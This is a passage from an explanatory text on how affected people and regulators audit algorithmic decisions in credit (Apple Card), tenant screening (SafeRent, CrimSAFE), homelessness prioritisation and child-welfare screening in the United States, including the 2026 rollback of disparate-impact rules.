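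Couples had two results to compare partly because Apple Card customers could not add a spouse as an "authorised user", who spends on the account without any check of their own credit history. Most people who share finances can do this with a credit card, but a husband and wife who both wanted an Apple Card had to apply separately. Many people complained to the department about this. Apple introduced a sharing feature in April 2021, which was convenient for families, but couples who share one account no longer have two credit limits to compare.

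### The New York investigation

The department had access to information that the couples did not. It obtained several thousand pages of records and written answers from Apple and Goldman Sachs, met with both companies and interviewed people who had complained. It also obtained the bank's data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, covering the period from the card's launch to the first complaints.

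Its analysts used regression, a method for estimating how an outcome varies with several factors at once. In a simple form, a regression for credit limits would fit the equation

limit = a + b·woman + c·score + d·income + e·debt + error

where "woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The number b estimates how far women's limits differ on average from those of men with the same credit score, income and debt. If b is clearly below zero, women are getting less than men whose finances look the same.

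The department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of unlawful disparate impact, which is discrimination that results from a rule that does not mention sex. The sample of 400,000 was large enough to detect a small gap. If half of the applicants were women and the bank refused about 20% of each sex, a sample of that size could reliably detect a difference in refusal rates of less than half a percentage point.

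The department also asked Goldman Sachs to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department. In every case, the bank identified factors such as missed payments, income or existing debt. All were lawful grounds for a decision, and the outcomes appeared consistent with the bank's policy.

The report does criticise the companies' customer service and lack of transparency. Goldman Sachs had been under pressure to launch by a particular date and seemed unprepared for customers who were surprised by its decisions. The six-month wait for an appeal made this worse, and how quickly the bank abolished it suggests that it was never necessary. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, later penalised both companies over the card, but its director at the time, Chopra, explained that this was for mishandling customers' disputes over charges.

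### Reasons for a refusal, but not for a limit

A US lender that refuses an application must tell the applicant why, in an adverse action notice. The department pointed out that federal law did not require lenders to explain the amount or terms of credit they granted. Goldman Sachs had approved Hansson's wife, so it did not have to tell her why her limit was a twentieth of her husband's.

Giving applicants reasons would probably have settled many of the complaints. If a wife's letter had listed a short credit history and her husband's had not, the couple could have seen that the bank was not treating their finances as shared. Reasons also help people catch mistakes. The department cites a 2013 Federal Trade Commission report, which found that 5% of consumers' credit reports contained errors serious enough to make borrowing more expensive.

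But a letter of this kind would be poor evidence of bias. "Short credit history" is a lawful reason, and a single letter doesn't show whether short histories are much more common among women than among men. Applicants would have to pool their letters to find out, much as Uber drivers pooled their pay records.

Apple and Goldman Sachs responded with general information. The card's website now describes the kinds of data the bank uses, including credit reports and income, and suggests ways to improve the chance of approval. In June 2020 the companies began inviting some rejected applicants to join a programme called Path to Apple Card, which sets steps such as paying off overdue balances and promises approval to those who complete them. By March 2021, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had obtained a card. The programme does not help existing cardholders who want to know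 why their credit limit is so low.

### People who expected better

Almost everyone who complained to the department after the tweets did so because earlier applications had led them to expect approval or a higher limit. They generally had good access to credit. This seriously limits what such an audit can find, because someone lenders often refuse has little reason to be surprised by another refusal.

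The department's report describes how such a history can build up. Payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, do not usually tell credit agencies when a customer repays, but unpaid loans frequently appear in credit reports. Someone who depends on these loans can therefore damage their credit record by missing payments but can hardly improve it by repaying. A refusal from Goldman Sachs would probably not surprise them, even if the bank's algorithm was at fault. The department heard only from people who complained, so its report cannot show how many others had equally odd results but did not complain.

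For a few months, Goldman Sachs also offered to reconsider some applicants with little or no credit history whom it would otherwise have refused. If they let Apple share their record of buying its devices, they could be approved for a limit of up to $2,500. The bank ended the scheme because the data did not make its decisions more accurate, and the department found nothing unlawful in it. But applicants who had expected a refusal might be satisfied with $2,500 and never ask what limits others had received.

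Comparing results with a spouse can help people detect sex bias, but it is much less useful for detecting racial bias, because most American couples are of the same race. One Twitter user quoted by Li and colleagues accused the card of racial bias because the bank had quoted a credit score 100 points below another agency's. That is weak evidence, since different companies calculate scores from different data and weigh them differently. To make a better case, the user would have needed the results of applicants of another race with similar credit files, and had no obvious way to find any.

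Fame also helped. The ten accounts whose tweets about the card drew the most likes and retweets all had more than 1,000 followers. Li and colleagues' classifier labeled under 4% of the 2,408 tweets as evidence. A few testimonies were enough to bring the case to a regulator within two days, mainly because of who gave them.

### The dispute over the finding

Many people did not accept the department's conclusion. Liz O'Sullivan wrote in TechCrunch in August 2021 that she had "no doubt" the algorithm discriminated, and that every other credit-scoring algorithm on the market did too. She added that the department's published method fell far short of the standards of modern algorithm auditors. Her certainty went beyond her evidence, because she also said that researchers had never had the data needed to check the claim.

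Her complaint about the method is more persuasive. The department's report omits the factors its regression controlled for, the estimated difference between women and men, and the margin of error. It also omits how the analysts determined applicants' sex, which the bank had not asked for. Analysts can estimate sex from first names, but this introduces errors, and random errors would tend to make a real difference look smaller.

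The choice of factors matters most. In the mortgage example, a regression that included mortgages would put b at exactly zero, because men and women with the same mortgage status get the same limit. A regression without them would show a large gap. Both results would be correct, because the lender treats a woman like a man with the same file, but its rule gives women as a group lower limits. Testing for disparate impact requires checking whether each factor that disadvantages women is justified, so an analysis that holds all of them fixed will miss the problem. The department may have handled this properly, but readers cannot tell from its report.

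In January 2022, Li and colleagues tried to check by filing a public records request, a legal demand for documents held by a public body. They asked for each applicant's gender, race, age, income, credit score, credit limit and, if possible, postcode. They report that the state had lost the investigation files and that the records it had kept did not indicate applicants' gender.

The department's letter of June 2022, which the paper reprints, does not mention losing any data. Its records officer wrote that a diligent search had not located any record containing all the data requested. Staff had found a spreadsheet with some of the data, but the department refused to release it. Goldman Sachs had asked the department to keep it secret as commercially sensitive, and the department agreed. The department also cited a state law that keeps bank examinations confidential, and the privacy of applicants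 whose dates of birth were in the file.

Li and colleagues object that the bank treated university researchers as a competitive threat. The letter is mainly about rival lenders, which could request the same file and work out from it how Goldman Sachs chose its customers. That is a reasonable worry about a spreadsheet of applicants, but a poor reason to leave the estimated difference between women and men out of a public report, since that number would identify nobody and reveal very little about the bank's formula. If the department really has no record of applicants' gender, it could not repeat its own test.

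The investigation is still much stronger evidence than the tweets on the main accusation, that Goldman Sachs gave women lower limits than men with the same finances. The regulator analyzed nearly 400,000 applications and had access to the bank's files, while the tweets were testimonies from couples who did not know what was in each other's credit records. The investigation is much less conclusive about whether the bank's criteria put women at a disadvantage. The department wrote that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, so a lender can perpetuate that discrimination while obeying the law.

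Wired's *The Apple Card Didn't 'See' Gender—and That's the Problem* (2019) makes a related objection in its title. A bank that does not record applicants' sex cannot easily check whether its decisions favour one sex. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, is partly responsible because it limits what lenders may ask about characteristics such as sex.

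### US lending rules in 2025 and 2026

The Act forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" sex, race and certain other characteristics. From 1977, Regulation B stated that Congress had intended an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) links the end of that test to an April 2025 executive order that told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their rules and enforcement.

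The CFPB, which writes Regulation B, removed the test in a final rule of 22 April 2026. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* now states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the agency received about 64,500 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and the rule took effect on 21 July. Berry's (2026) *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August.

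The legal dispute is over the phrase "on the basis of" in the Act. The CFPB reads it as referring to a lender's reasons, not the effects of a decision (KPMG, 2026). Fair-housing groups filed a complaint in a federal court in Washington in May, arguing that Congress, the courts and regulators had all taken the opposite view for fifty years (NFHA, 2026). They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments are scheduled to run into December 2026 (Consumer Finance Monitor). Two more organisations sued in Massachusetts in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

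The change weakens the kind of claim that applicants are best placed to support. People who compare their credit limits can sometimes show that one group does worse, but they can rarely show why. A large enough gap could require the lender to justify its policy under the effects test, but under the new rule it counts only as evidence that the lender discriminated on purpose.

State laws may still allow disparate-impact claims, because the rule does not alter them. It also leaves the Fair Housing Act unchanged, but that act covers mortgages, not credit cards. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general declared in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending and other fields. Lenders are contesting some of these state laws. *MBA files lawsuit to halt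 New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* (Lee, 2026) reported that month on a challenge by the Mortgage Bankers Association.

Outsiders will also get less data on lending to small businesses. In May 2026 the CFPB cut back a planned collection of this data, so lenders will not have to report their prices or their reasons for refusing an application. Lenders must still send adverse action notices, but the changes to Regulation B do not require them to explain a credit limit, so a woman who gets a twentieth of her husband's limit still has no federal right to an explanation.

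## Housing: tenant screening and homelessness scores

Apple Card applicants knew that a bank was assessing them, and each saw the credit limit it offered. When people apply to rent a home in the United States, a screening company may score them without their knowing it or seeing the score, because they deal only with the landlord. Homeless people who ask for housing can be in a similar position, dealing only with a case manager.

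### From application to refusal

A rental applicant typically gives the landlord personal details, proof of income and references, and consents to background checks. The landlord passes the details to a tenant-screening company, which searches for the applicant's credit history, criminal record and past evictions. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *AI + Tenant Screening* reports that over 90% of landlords require screening.

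Screening companies used to send landlords applicants' records and leave the judgment to them. Many now send a risk score or a recommendation to accept or decline. *Screened Out of Housing* (2024), by the campaign group TechEquity, surveyed about 400 landlords in California. About 60% said they received the underlying records, half received a recommendation and 27% received a risk score. About 38% received only a score or only a recommendation, and 37% followed the company's advice without further review.

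The applicant, the landlord and the screening company each see a different part of the process. For the score sold by SafeRent Solutions, the subject of a lawsuit in Massachusetts, the division is roughly this:

| | Applicant | Landlord | Screening company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | Perhaps after a refusal | Yes | Yes |
| The minimum score for approval | Perhaps after a refusal | Yes, and chooses it | Yes |
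| The weight of each factor | No | No | Yes |
| Other applicants' scores | No | Its own applicants' | All its clients' applicants' |

The landlord is the direct user and may see hundreds of scores over the years, but has little reason to look for bias in them. The screening company has by far the most data. According to ProPublica's *How Your Shadow Credit Score Could Decide Whether You Get an Apartment*, one such company, RealPage, says it draws on 30 million lease outcomes and saves landlords an average of $31 per apartment per year. But even a database of that size records whether a tenant paid the rent only if some landlord accepted them, so the people a score wrongly excludes leave little evidence of the mistake.

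### Housing adverts and chatbots

Other parts of the housing market are much easier to test. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) describes paired testing, in which human testers approach the same landlord, as the standard method of enforcing fair-housing law. Researchers have adapted the idea to websites. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (2021) describes how Asplund and colleagues used sock puppets (simulated users) to look for race and gender discrimination in online housing adverts and for bias in the ranking of search results.

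Chatbots that give housing advice are even easier to audit. Liu and colleagues sent GPT-4 about 168,000 prompts about renting and buying, varying details such as the person's race, gender and source of income, and found that it steered people of different races towards different places. Samad and colleagues then tested seven models in four cities. Steering varied so much between cities that a result from one does little to predict the result in another.

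These methods cannot audit tenant scores. A simulated user has no credit history for a screening company to find, and two human testers would have different credit files. Testers who view a flat can record how a letting agent treats them, but the score comes later, after they have consented to a search of their records.

### Mary Louis and SafeRent

In spring 2021, Mary Louis, a Black security guard, applied for a flat in a suburb in eastern Massachusetts. Her housing voucher, a government subsidy for low-income tenants that goes straight to the landlord, covered about 69% of her rent. Her landlord of 17 years said she always paid on time. The Guardian's *She didn't get an apartment because of an AI-generated score* (2024) reports that the property manager who showed her round expected no difficulty.

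More than two months later, the management company emailed Louis to say that a "third party service" had denied her tenancy because her SafeRent score was too low. She had scored 324 and needed 443. She offered references from her landlord and employer, but the company, Metropolitan Management Group, replied that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result.

SafeRent's 11-page report on Louis gave her score and a recommendation to decline, but did not explain how SafeRent had calculated the score or what it meant. The report indicated that the management company, Metropolitan, had set the minimum score, although Metropolitan had told Louis that it could not override it.

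In 2022 Louis and Monica Douglas, another Black voucher holder, sued both companies. The judge's *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023) summarises their account of the model. It produced a score between 200 and 800 from factors such as credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts and evictions, weighting each by how well it predicted "lease performance". It ignored housing vouchers. Landlords could not change the model, and SafeRent did not disclose the weights, so landlords chose a minimum score without knowing how SafeRent calculated scores.

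The plaintiffs' central claim was disparate impact, but they had to make it without SafeRent's data, so they could not say what scores Black, Hispanic and white applicants had received. They relied instead on national credit statistics from October 2021, when the median credit score was 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers. A tenant score that depends heavily on credit history would likely reproduce some of that gap.

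Their other argument was that the score ignored Louis's voucher. If her rent had been $2,000, the housing authority would have paid the landlord about $1,380, leaving her to pay $620. A model that ignores the voucher treats her as responsible for the full $2,000. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs, says vouchers cover over 73% of the rent on average. The argument is convincing but limited, because a tenant with a voucher can still miss her own share. Only SafeRent's records could show how well the score predicted those missed payments.

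In July 2023 Judge Kelley let the main claims proceed: racial discrimination under the federal Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law, and discrimination against voucher holders under Massachusetts law. She dismissed claims under a state consumer-protection statute, according to a copy of the plaintiffs' lawyers' case page in the AI Incident Database. SafeRent had argued that the Fair Housing Act did not apply to it, but the federal government disputed this in a statement to the court. Orrick (2023), a law firm, notes that in Massachusetts a company can also be liable for helping someone else discriminate. At this stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling is not evidence that the score was biased.

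The parties settled, and the court gave final approval on 20 November 2024. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC* lists the terms. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, of which up to $1.175 million was for tenants and the rest for lawyers' fees and costs. For at least five years, it must not recommend accepting or declining applicants who use vouchers. It also must not give landlords scores for these applicants unless an independent fair-housing organisation has validated a new scoring system.

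SafeRent admitted no fault. It said it still believed its scores were lawful but that litigation was "time-consuming and expensive". The company had also argued that landlords made the final decision (Fortune, 2024), although Metropolitan had told Louis that they did not.

The settlement changed a product, which few of the user-driven audits described so far achieved, but because there was no trial, there was no public finding on how SafeRent's scores differed by race. The settlement's restrictions on scoring also don't help an applicant who has poor credit, a perfect record of paying rent and no voucher. A different management company had rejected Douglas because of her SafeRent screening, but it allowed appeals and accepted her after a local housing group helped her make one.

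### The Connecticut case over CrimSAFE

SafeRent, then called CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, faced an earlier lawsuit over CrimSAFE, a product that searches for applicants' criminal records. The facts come from the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's ruling in *Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions* (2026).

In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger flat in her building in Connecticut so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a severe brain injury, could live with her. The management company, WinnResidential, ran his details through the screening software CrimSAFE and refused him. The on-site manager could see only the words "Record(s) Found", because WinnResidential had set the software to hide the details from local staff, though its senior managers could see them. WinnResidential sent the Arroyos an adverse action notice, but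 it never reached them.

Arroyo asked CoreLogic for the report. CoreLogic first demanded a power of attorney, which Mikhail was too badly injured to grant. It later said it would accept a copy of the certificate that made her his legal conservator if the copy showed the court's seal, but she never sent one that did. In December 2016 she learned from WinnResidential that the record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania. By April 2017 the charge was gone, and in June, 14 months after the refusal, WinnResidential let Mikhail move in. The appeal judges accepted that Arroyo could have resolved the charge sooner if she had seen the report.

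Arroyo and the Connecticut Fair Housing Center sued CoreLogic, arguing that refusals based on criminal records had a disparate impact on Hispanic and African American applicants. On 20 February 2026 the appeal court ruled for CoreLogic on every claim. It held that the Fair Housing Act can apply to a company that is not a landlord, but only if the company directly caused the refusal. The court found that CoreLogic had not, because WinnResidential had made the decision and had chosen which offences counted, how many years back to search and which employees could see the results. The court also overturned a finding that CoreLogic had broken credit-reporting law, because Arroyo had never supplied valid proof of her authority.

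The ruling puts the responsibility on the landlord, WinnResidential. But when Arroyo complained to a state commission, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind criminal-record findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports.

The decision may not protect a company that sells scores. Landlords using CrimSAFE choose which kinds of offence matter, but those using the SafeRent score choose only a cut-off on a scale that SafeRent designed. The decision also binds federal courts in Connecticut, New York and Vermont, but not in Massachusetts.

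The court's decision that the Fair Housing Center had no right to sue is a more general obstacle for audits. To sue, an organisation must have suffered an injury of its own, and the court held that spending money to investigate CoreLogic and help the people it had affected did not count. A single tenant sees only one refusal, so someone usually has to collect many refusals to support a claim about a whole group. Organisations that do this work can still support a tenant's lawsuit, but within the Second Circuit they can no longer bring their own on the basis of what they spent on the investigation.

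### What tenants learn, and when

Tenants mainly find out about a screening report through the kind of notice that failed to reach the Arroyos. Federal law requires landlords to name the company behind a negative report, but they don't have to hand over the report, according to The Markup, a news site that investigates technology. The tenant has to request it from the company and dispute any mistakes. The company then has 30 days to respond, by which time somebody else may have the flat. Tenants cannot check all their reports in advance because there are an estimated 2,000 screening companies.

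This procedure helps tenants correct a specific error, such as a stranger's eviction in their file, but it is of little use for finding bias. A tenant who is given the company's name still does not learn how much each factor counted, whether a slightly better record would have changed the decision, or how other applicants fared.

There is little evidence on how many renters know about their scores. When TechEquity asked about 1,100 California renters to name the company that had screened them, only 3% named a screening company, and 76% named their landlord or property manager. TechEquity's *Screened Out of Housing Update* (2025) added renters in Georgia and North Carolina, and the share who named a screening company remained 3% of about 2,200 people. These answers don't support TechEquity's conclusion that renters overwhelmingly do not know whether an algorithm was the reason for a refusal,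 because people can know that a company scored them and forget its name.

The same group obtained better evidence that some renters do find out. It asked the California Civil Rights Department for housing complaints containing the word "score". There were none in the five years before 2018, but they then became common and peaked in 2023. Some may concern ordinary credit scores.

White renters in the California survey were more than twice as likely as Black or Latino renters to have an application accepted, and the gap persisted after TechEquity accounted for factors such as income. But the survey did not compare renters who had been scored by a company with those who had not, and TechEquity acknowledges that it cannot show that screening software caused the gap.

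In 2024 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued guidance on many of these problems. It called on landlords to publish their criteria, explain refusals in detail and let applicants correct mistakes, and on screening companies to check their systems against the Fair Housing Act. The guidance was not legally binding, and by April 2025 TechEquity was warning that the federal government was scaling back enforcement. That month's executive order against disparate impact removed much of the pressure to comply, since credit and eviction criteria rarely mention a protected group. Tenants can still bring disparate-impact claims themselves, which the Supreme Court recognised under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit was still applying HUD's rule on these claims in Arroyo's case ten months after the order.

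### A questionnaire for homeless people in Los Angeles

Agencies that house homeless people have far more applicants than homes, and HUD requires them to use some system for prioritizing applicants if they want certain federal funds. Many adopted a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT, which two consulting groups released in 2013. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.'s Homelessness Scoring System* (2023) explains that a case manager asks the questions aloud and gives points for certain answers. The total ranges from 0 to 17, and people with higher scores generally get priority for permanent housing.

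The questions used to score homeless people are personal, and include whether someone shares needles, owes money or has recently been beaten up. A person gets one point for having taken an ambulance, or talked to the police after witnessing a crime, at least four times in six months. The arithmetic is simple enough that people with the instructions could work out their own score, but they are not supposed to know they have one. The 35-page packet for case managers in Los Angeles says in capitals: "DO NOT VOLUNTEER THE SCORE OR THE SCORING PROCESS."

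Chantel Jones, a Black woman who was living in a shelter on Los Angeles's skid row, nevertheless discovered that she had scored too low for housing. She asked her case manager why, and he didn't know. The Markup's *L.A.'s Scoring System for Subsidized Housing* (2023) tells her story alongside an analysis of more than 130,000 surveys going back to 2016, which the site had obtained through public records requests. In 2021 these shares of each group scored high enough for the top priority group:

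| Age | White | Latino | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 67% | 56% | 46% |
| 25 and over | 39% | 35% | 33% |

The gaps persisted from year to year. Reliably detecting the difference between white and Black people would have taken results from about 84 young people in each group, by the formula for comparing two groups' outcomes, or about 1,000 older adults in each. People in shelters could conceivably have pooled 168 results if they had known the results existed. Jones told the site that she hadn't thought much about racial disparities at the time because she was trying to get housed.

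A gap in scores could reflect a real difference in danger between groups rather than bias in the questionnaire. A team led by Eric Rice of the University of Southern California tested this by comparing scores with county records, including psychiatric holds. Black clients were 6% more likely than white clients to have a score that understated their vulnerability. Dennis Culhane, a professor of social policy, doubts that the scores mean much for anyone, and compared the tool's ability to predict death, jailing or hospitalization to "flipping a coin". He suggested that Black people score lower because they are more reluctant to discuss their dealings with doctors and the police.

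Reluctance to answer sensitive questions could produce the gap. Suppose everyone in two groups would score 10 points if they answered fully, with six of those points coming from sensitive questions. If people in the first group disclose 90% of the sensitive facts, they average 4 + 5.4 = 9.4 points. If people in the second disclose 70%, they average 4 + 4.2 = 8.2. The second group would then wait longer for housing, even though its members were equally vulnerable and case managers applied the same rules to everyone.

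The scores' effect on who got a home is less clear. A 2018 report by the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which oversees the survey, found that Black people were slightly overrepresented in its permanent housing programmes compared with their share of the homeless population, while Latino people were slightly underrepresented. Buildings also have their own entry rules, and LAHSA's figures include people who found a home on their own. Still, staff who match people to homes said they started with the people who had the highest scores.

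LAHSA was already planning to replace the questionnaire when the analysis appeared. The Markup's *L.A. Is Changing How It Scores Vulnerability of Unhoused People* (2024) reported a year later that the agency had given the score less importance and that anyone with at least 8 points could get priority, depending on other factors. OrgCode, one of the two consulting groups behind the VI-SPDAT, had announced in 2020 that it would phase out its support, partly because of concerns about race.

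### The Allegheny Housing Assessment

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which also scores families in child-welfare cases, replaced its questionnaire with a model that uses existing records. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023) use a pseudonym for the tool they studied in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, but their description fits the Allegheny Housing Assessment. The county had found the old questions slow to work through, potentially inaccurate and distressing; one asked whether people had exchanged sex for money.

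Under the new system, a county worker presses a button and the software retrieves the applicant's records from the county database. It estimates how likely the person is, if they stay homeless for the next 12 months, to visit an emergency room more than four times, have a mental-health hospital stay paid for by Medicaid (public health insurance for people with low incomes), or go to jail. It turns these estimates into a score from 1 to 10, and the worker puts the person on the waiting lists that match the score. The worker can use a questionnaire instead if the county has held data on the person for less than 90 days or if the score seems wrong to the worker.

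Even the county workers who use the system directly know little about it. Workers told the researchers that they were not allowed to learn how the model weighed different factors, and one said the developers had told her supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage". The county had published detailed technical reports on the model, but they were so long and hard to follow that neither the workers nor the people they scored could make much use of them.

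Kuo and colleagues turned the reports into eight comic strips, each about one design decision, such as what the model should predict or which data it should use. Each strip set the scene, then left a panel blank with an open question. Participants first said how they would design that part, then read comments from earlier participants, and finally saw the last panel, which showed what the county had done. The 21 participants were four county workers, five staff of non-profit services, and 12 people who were or had been homeless. Their individual sessions lasted 108 minutes on average.

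Many of their criticisms concerned the choice of outcomes. Some people visit emergency rooms to get out of the cold, while others distrust hospitals and stay away even when they are ill. One county worker described someone who goes to the emergency room every week and then stops because they have moved into a tent, so their record improves while their health gets worse. A service provider pointed out that hospital and jail stays are expensive for public agencies, and suspected that the model measured cost to the system more than harm to the person.

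Others noted that some people would be missing from the data. Free clinics and street medical teams often keep no records the county can use, and a young person newly on the street has hardly any history. One worker was trying to help a man with schizophrenia who had spent two years in abandoned houses and had scored only 3. She could request an exception, but that took a lot of work, and she said workers were "really not supposed to" switch to the questionnaire.

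These are hypotheses from 21 people, whom the researchers recruited largely through the county and local services. None of them could test the hypotheses by changing a record and rerunning the model. They also disagreed, for example over whether the model should consider race. The county could check some of the claims, such as whether people whose emergency visits suddenly stop are more likely to die than those whose visits continue. It could not check the claim about free clinics from its own database, because the database lacks that information. An outside auditor with full access to the model and the data might not have thought to raise these issues.

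### Reasons for keeping scores secret

The stated reason for the instruction in Los Angeles was that people might feel alienated if staff referred to them as numbers. That is a good reason for tact, but concealment can harm the people being scored. Rice's team found that people often did not know how the agency would use their answers, and that many were therefore afraid to be honest. This lowers their scores, because the system awards points for admitting to problems. Jones took the survey again with a case manager she trusted more, revealed more about her drinking and mental health, and scored higher. She moved into a studio flat about a year later. Anyone could ask for a new survey, but people who did not know about the score had no reason to ask.

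A more serious argument for secrecy is that people may lie if they know which answers earn points. Because there are too few homes, someone who exaggerates to score 17 makes a person who answered truthfully wait longer. The risk is real, since one formerly homeless man told Kuo and colleagues how he did well on the Allegheny questionnaire: "I'm a really good test taker. That's how I got in."

But secrecy did not stop exaggeration in Los Angeles, because the case managers knew the rules. Berenice Hernandez-Rodriguez and Evelin Montoya match people to vacancies there, and Montoya told The Markup that some case managers were "notorious for everybody on their caseload being a 17". A homeless person's chances therefore depend partly on how honest their case manager is. An agency could also tell people that it scores them, and what they scored, without publishing the points for each answer. Some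 people would use this to change their answers at a second interview and raise their score, but the agency could check new claims against medical or police records.

The fear of false answers is a much weaker reason for hiding how a model works when the model uses existing records. Nobody can invent a past hospital stay, though people might make extra emergency visits if they knew that these counted. Tenant scores are similar, because an applicant cannot make up a long credit history. SafeRent has a commercial interest in keeping its weights from competitors, but it could still tell a tenant which debts lowered her score most.

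Workers in Allegheny County's government described another objection, that people without technical training could not say anything useful about such a complex system. Kuo and colleagues' sessions are good evidence against it. They also showed a practical benefit of openness. One participant, who had been a foster child and now had serious health problems, realised that the county's records about her were out of date and decided to send it current medical documents.

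## Child welfare: scores that families do not see

Allegheny County scores people who apply for housing, but it also scores families who have not applied for anything. It does this when someone calls a hotline to report that a child may be neglected. Investigations by child protective services are common in the United States. *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services* (Chouldechova, 2020) cites an estimate that 37.4% of children experience one by the age of 18.

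In August 2016, Allegheny County gave its call screeners, who recommend which reports to investigate, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it works. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also led the tool's development, so the paper is well informed but not independent.

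### From a hotline call to a decision

State staff first sort each report by the kind of allegation. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of any report that meets its definition of abuse, whatever the score. The score matters only for the other reports, about 85% of the total. Most of these allege neglect, such as inadequate housing or a parent's drug use.

The call screener reads the allegation and looks up the people involved in the Data Warehouse, a county database that links records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other public services. The screener then runs the tool, which estimates the probability that a court will order each child in the household removed from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool uses records about the children, their parents, other members of the household and the alleged perpetrator, but not their race.

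The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers about 5% of the children in the developers' test data, so a 20 means that a child's estimated risk is in the top 5%. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 are removed, so even the highest score does not mean that removal is likely.

The screener sees a single result for the household, based on the highest score of any child. Under the rules in force in 2023, a score of 18 or more in a household with a child under 16 triggers a "high-risk protocol". The screener sees that label instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrules the default. If every child is at least seven and scores 12 or less, the tool displays a low-risk label and recommends no investigation. Otherwise the screener sees the number and gets no recommendation. (The county has changed the cut-offs several times.)

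If the county investigates, a different worker visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and must finish within 60 days. That investigator does not see the score.

### What a family can find out

Families cannot find out their scores, and neither can their lawyers, according to the Associated Press' *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (2022). A July 2026 paper by Rittenhouse and colleagues still describes the score as invisible outside the screening process.

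Families also cannot submit test cases. The only way to enter a household into the system is to report it to the hotline, and a paired test would require two households whose county records differed in only one respect. It is just as hard for families to find other cases to compare with their own, because other investigated families do not know their scores, family court hearings are closed, and the court records are sealed. Parents may never learn about a call that the screener dismissed. Even the Associated Press could not identify a family that the tool had marked for mandatory investigation.

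The county has a good reason to keep scores from investigators. An investigator who knew that a family had scored 20 might see danger in an untidy kitchen, and Rittenhouse and colleagues note that hiding the score should keep it from directly affecting later decisions. Parents who knew their score might mention it to the investigator, so the same reasoning could justify withholding it from them until the investigation ends, but not permanently. Officials in Larimer County, Colorado, which was testing a similar tool in 2022, planned to tell families their scores. One manager there, Thad Paul, called it "unethical not to share the score with families".

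Allegheny County does publish a lot about the model. Its website carries a 241-page technical report, and Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan say they make their models public. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) recounts that the county also commissioned an ethical analysis before the launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. The ethical analysis described such models as "more transparent than alternatives", since nobody can publish a screener's private reasoning. That is true, but this transparency helps statisticians judge the model without telling a parent how it used her own records.

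### The ACLU's analysis

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation, got much further by asking the county for its data. The county gave them anonymised records of reports from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables, and the weights of several versions of the model. It also gave them three months of records from the tool's use in early 2021. The researchers could then recalculate scores, change the rules and retrain the model, which is far more than black-box access allows. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* presented the results in 2023.

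Under the high-risk rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households in the older reports as high risk. The researchers counted a household as Black if the report listed at least one Black person. These percentages describe the tool's labels, not the screeners' decisions.

Much of the gap appears only when the tool reduces a household to its highest score. When the researchers looked at children individually, similar shares of Black and other children received each score, except at 1 and 20. Using the highest score raises the result for large families. If 15% of children scored 18 or more and siblings' scores were independent, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of at least one such score, and a family with three would have a 39% chance (1 − 0.85³). Siblings share most of their records, so the real increase must be smaller. But family size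 does not explain the racial gap, because Black households also scored higher than other households of the same size.

The researchers also objected to records that never expire. The model they studied considered whether anyone in the household had ever been in the county jail or on juvenile probation, or had ever been eligible for certain public benefits. A parent cannot remove such a record by changing her behaviour. The records were also much more common in Black households:

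| Record of at least one household member | Black households | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Ever eligible for public benefits | 97% | 80% |

To see whether these permanent records were useful, the researchers retrained the model without them and compared the AUC, the developers' measure of accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who was later removed has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not. It fell from 0.739 to 0.737, so without the records the model ordered about two fewer such pairs correctly in every thousand.

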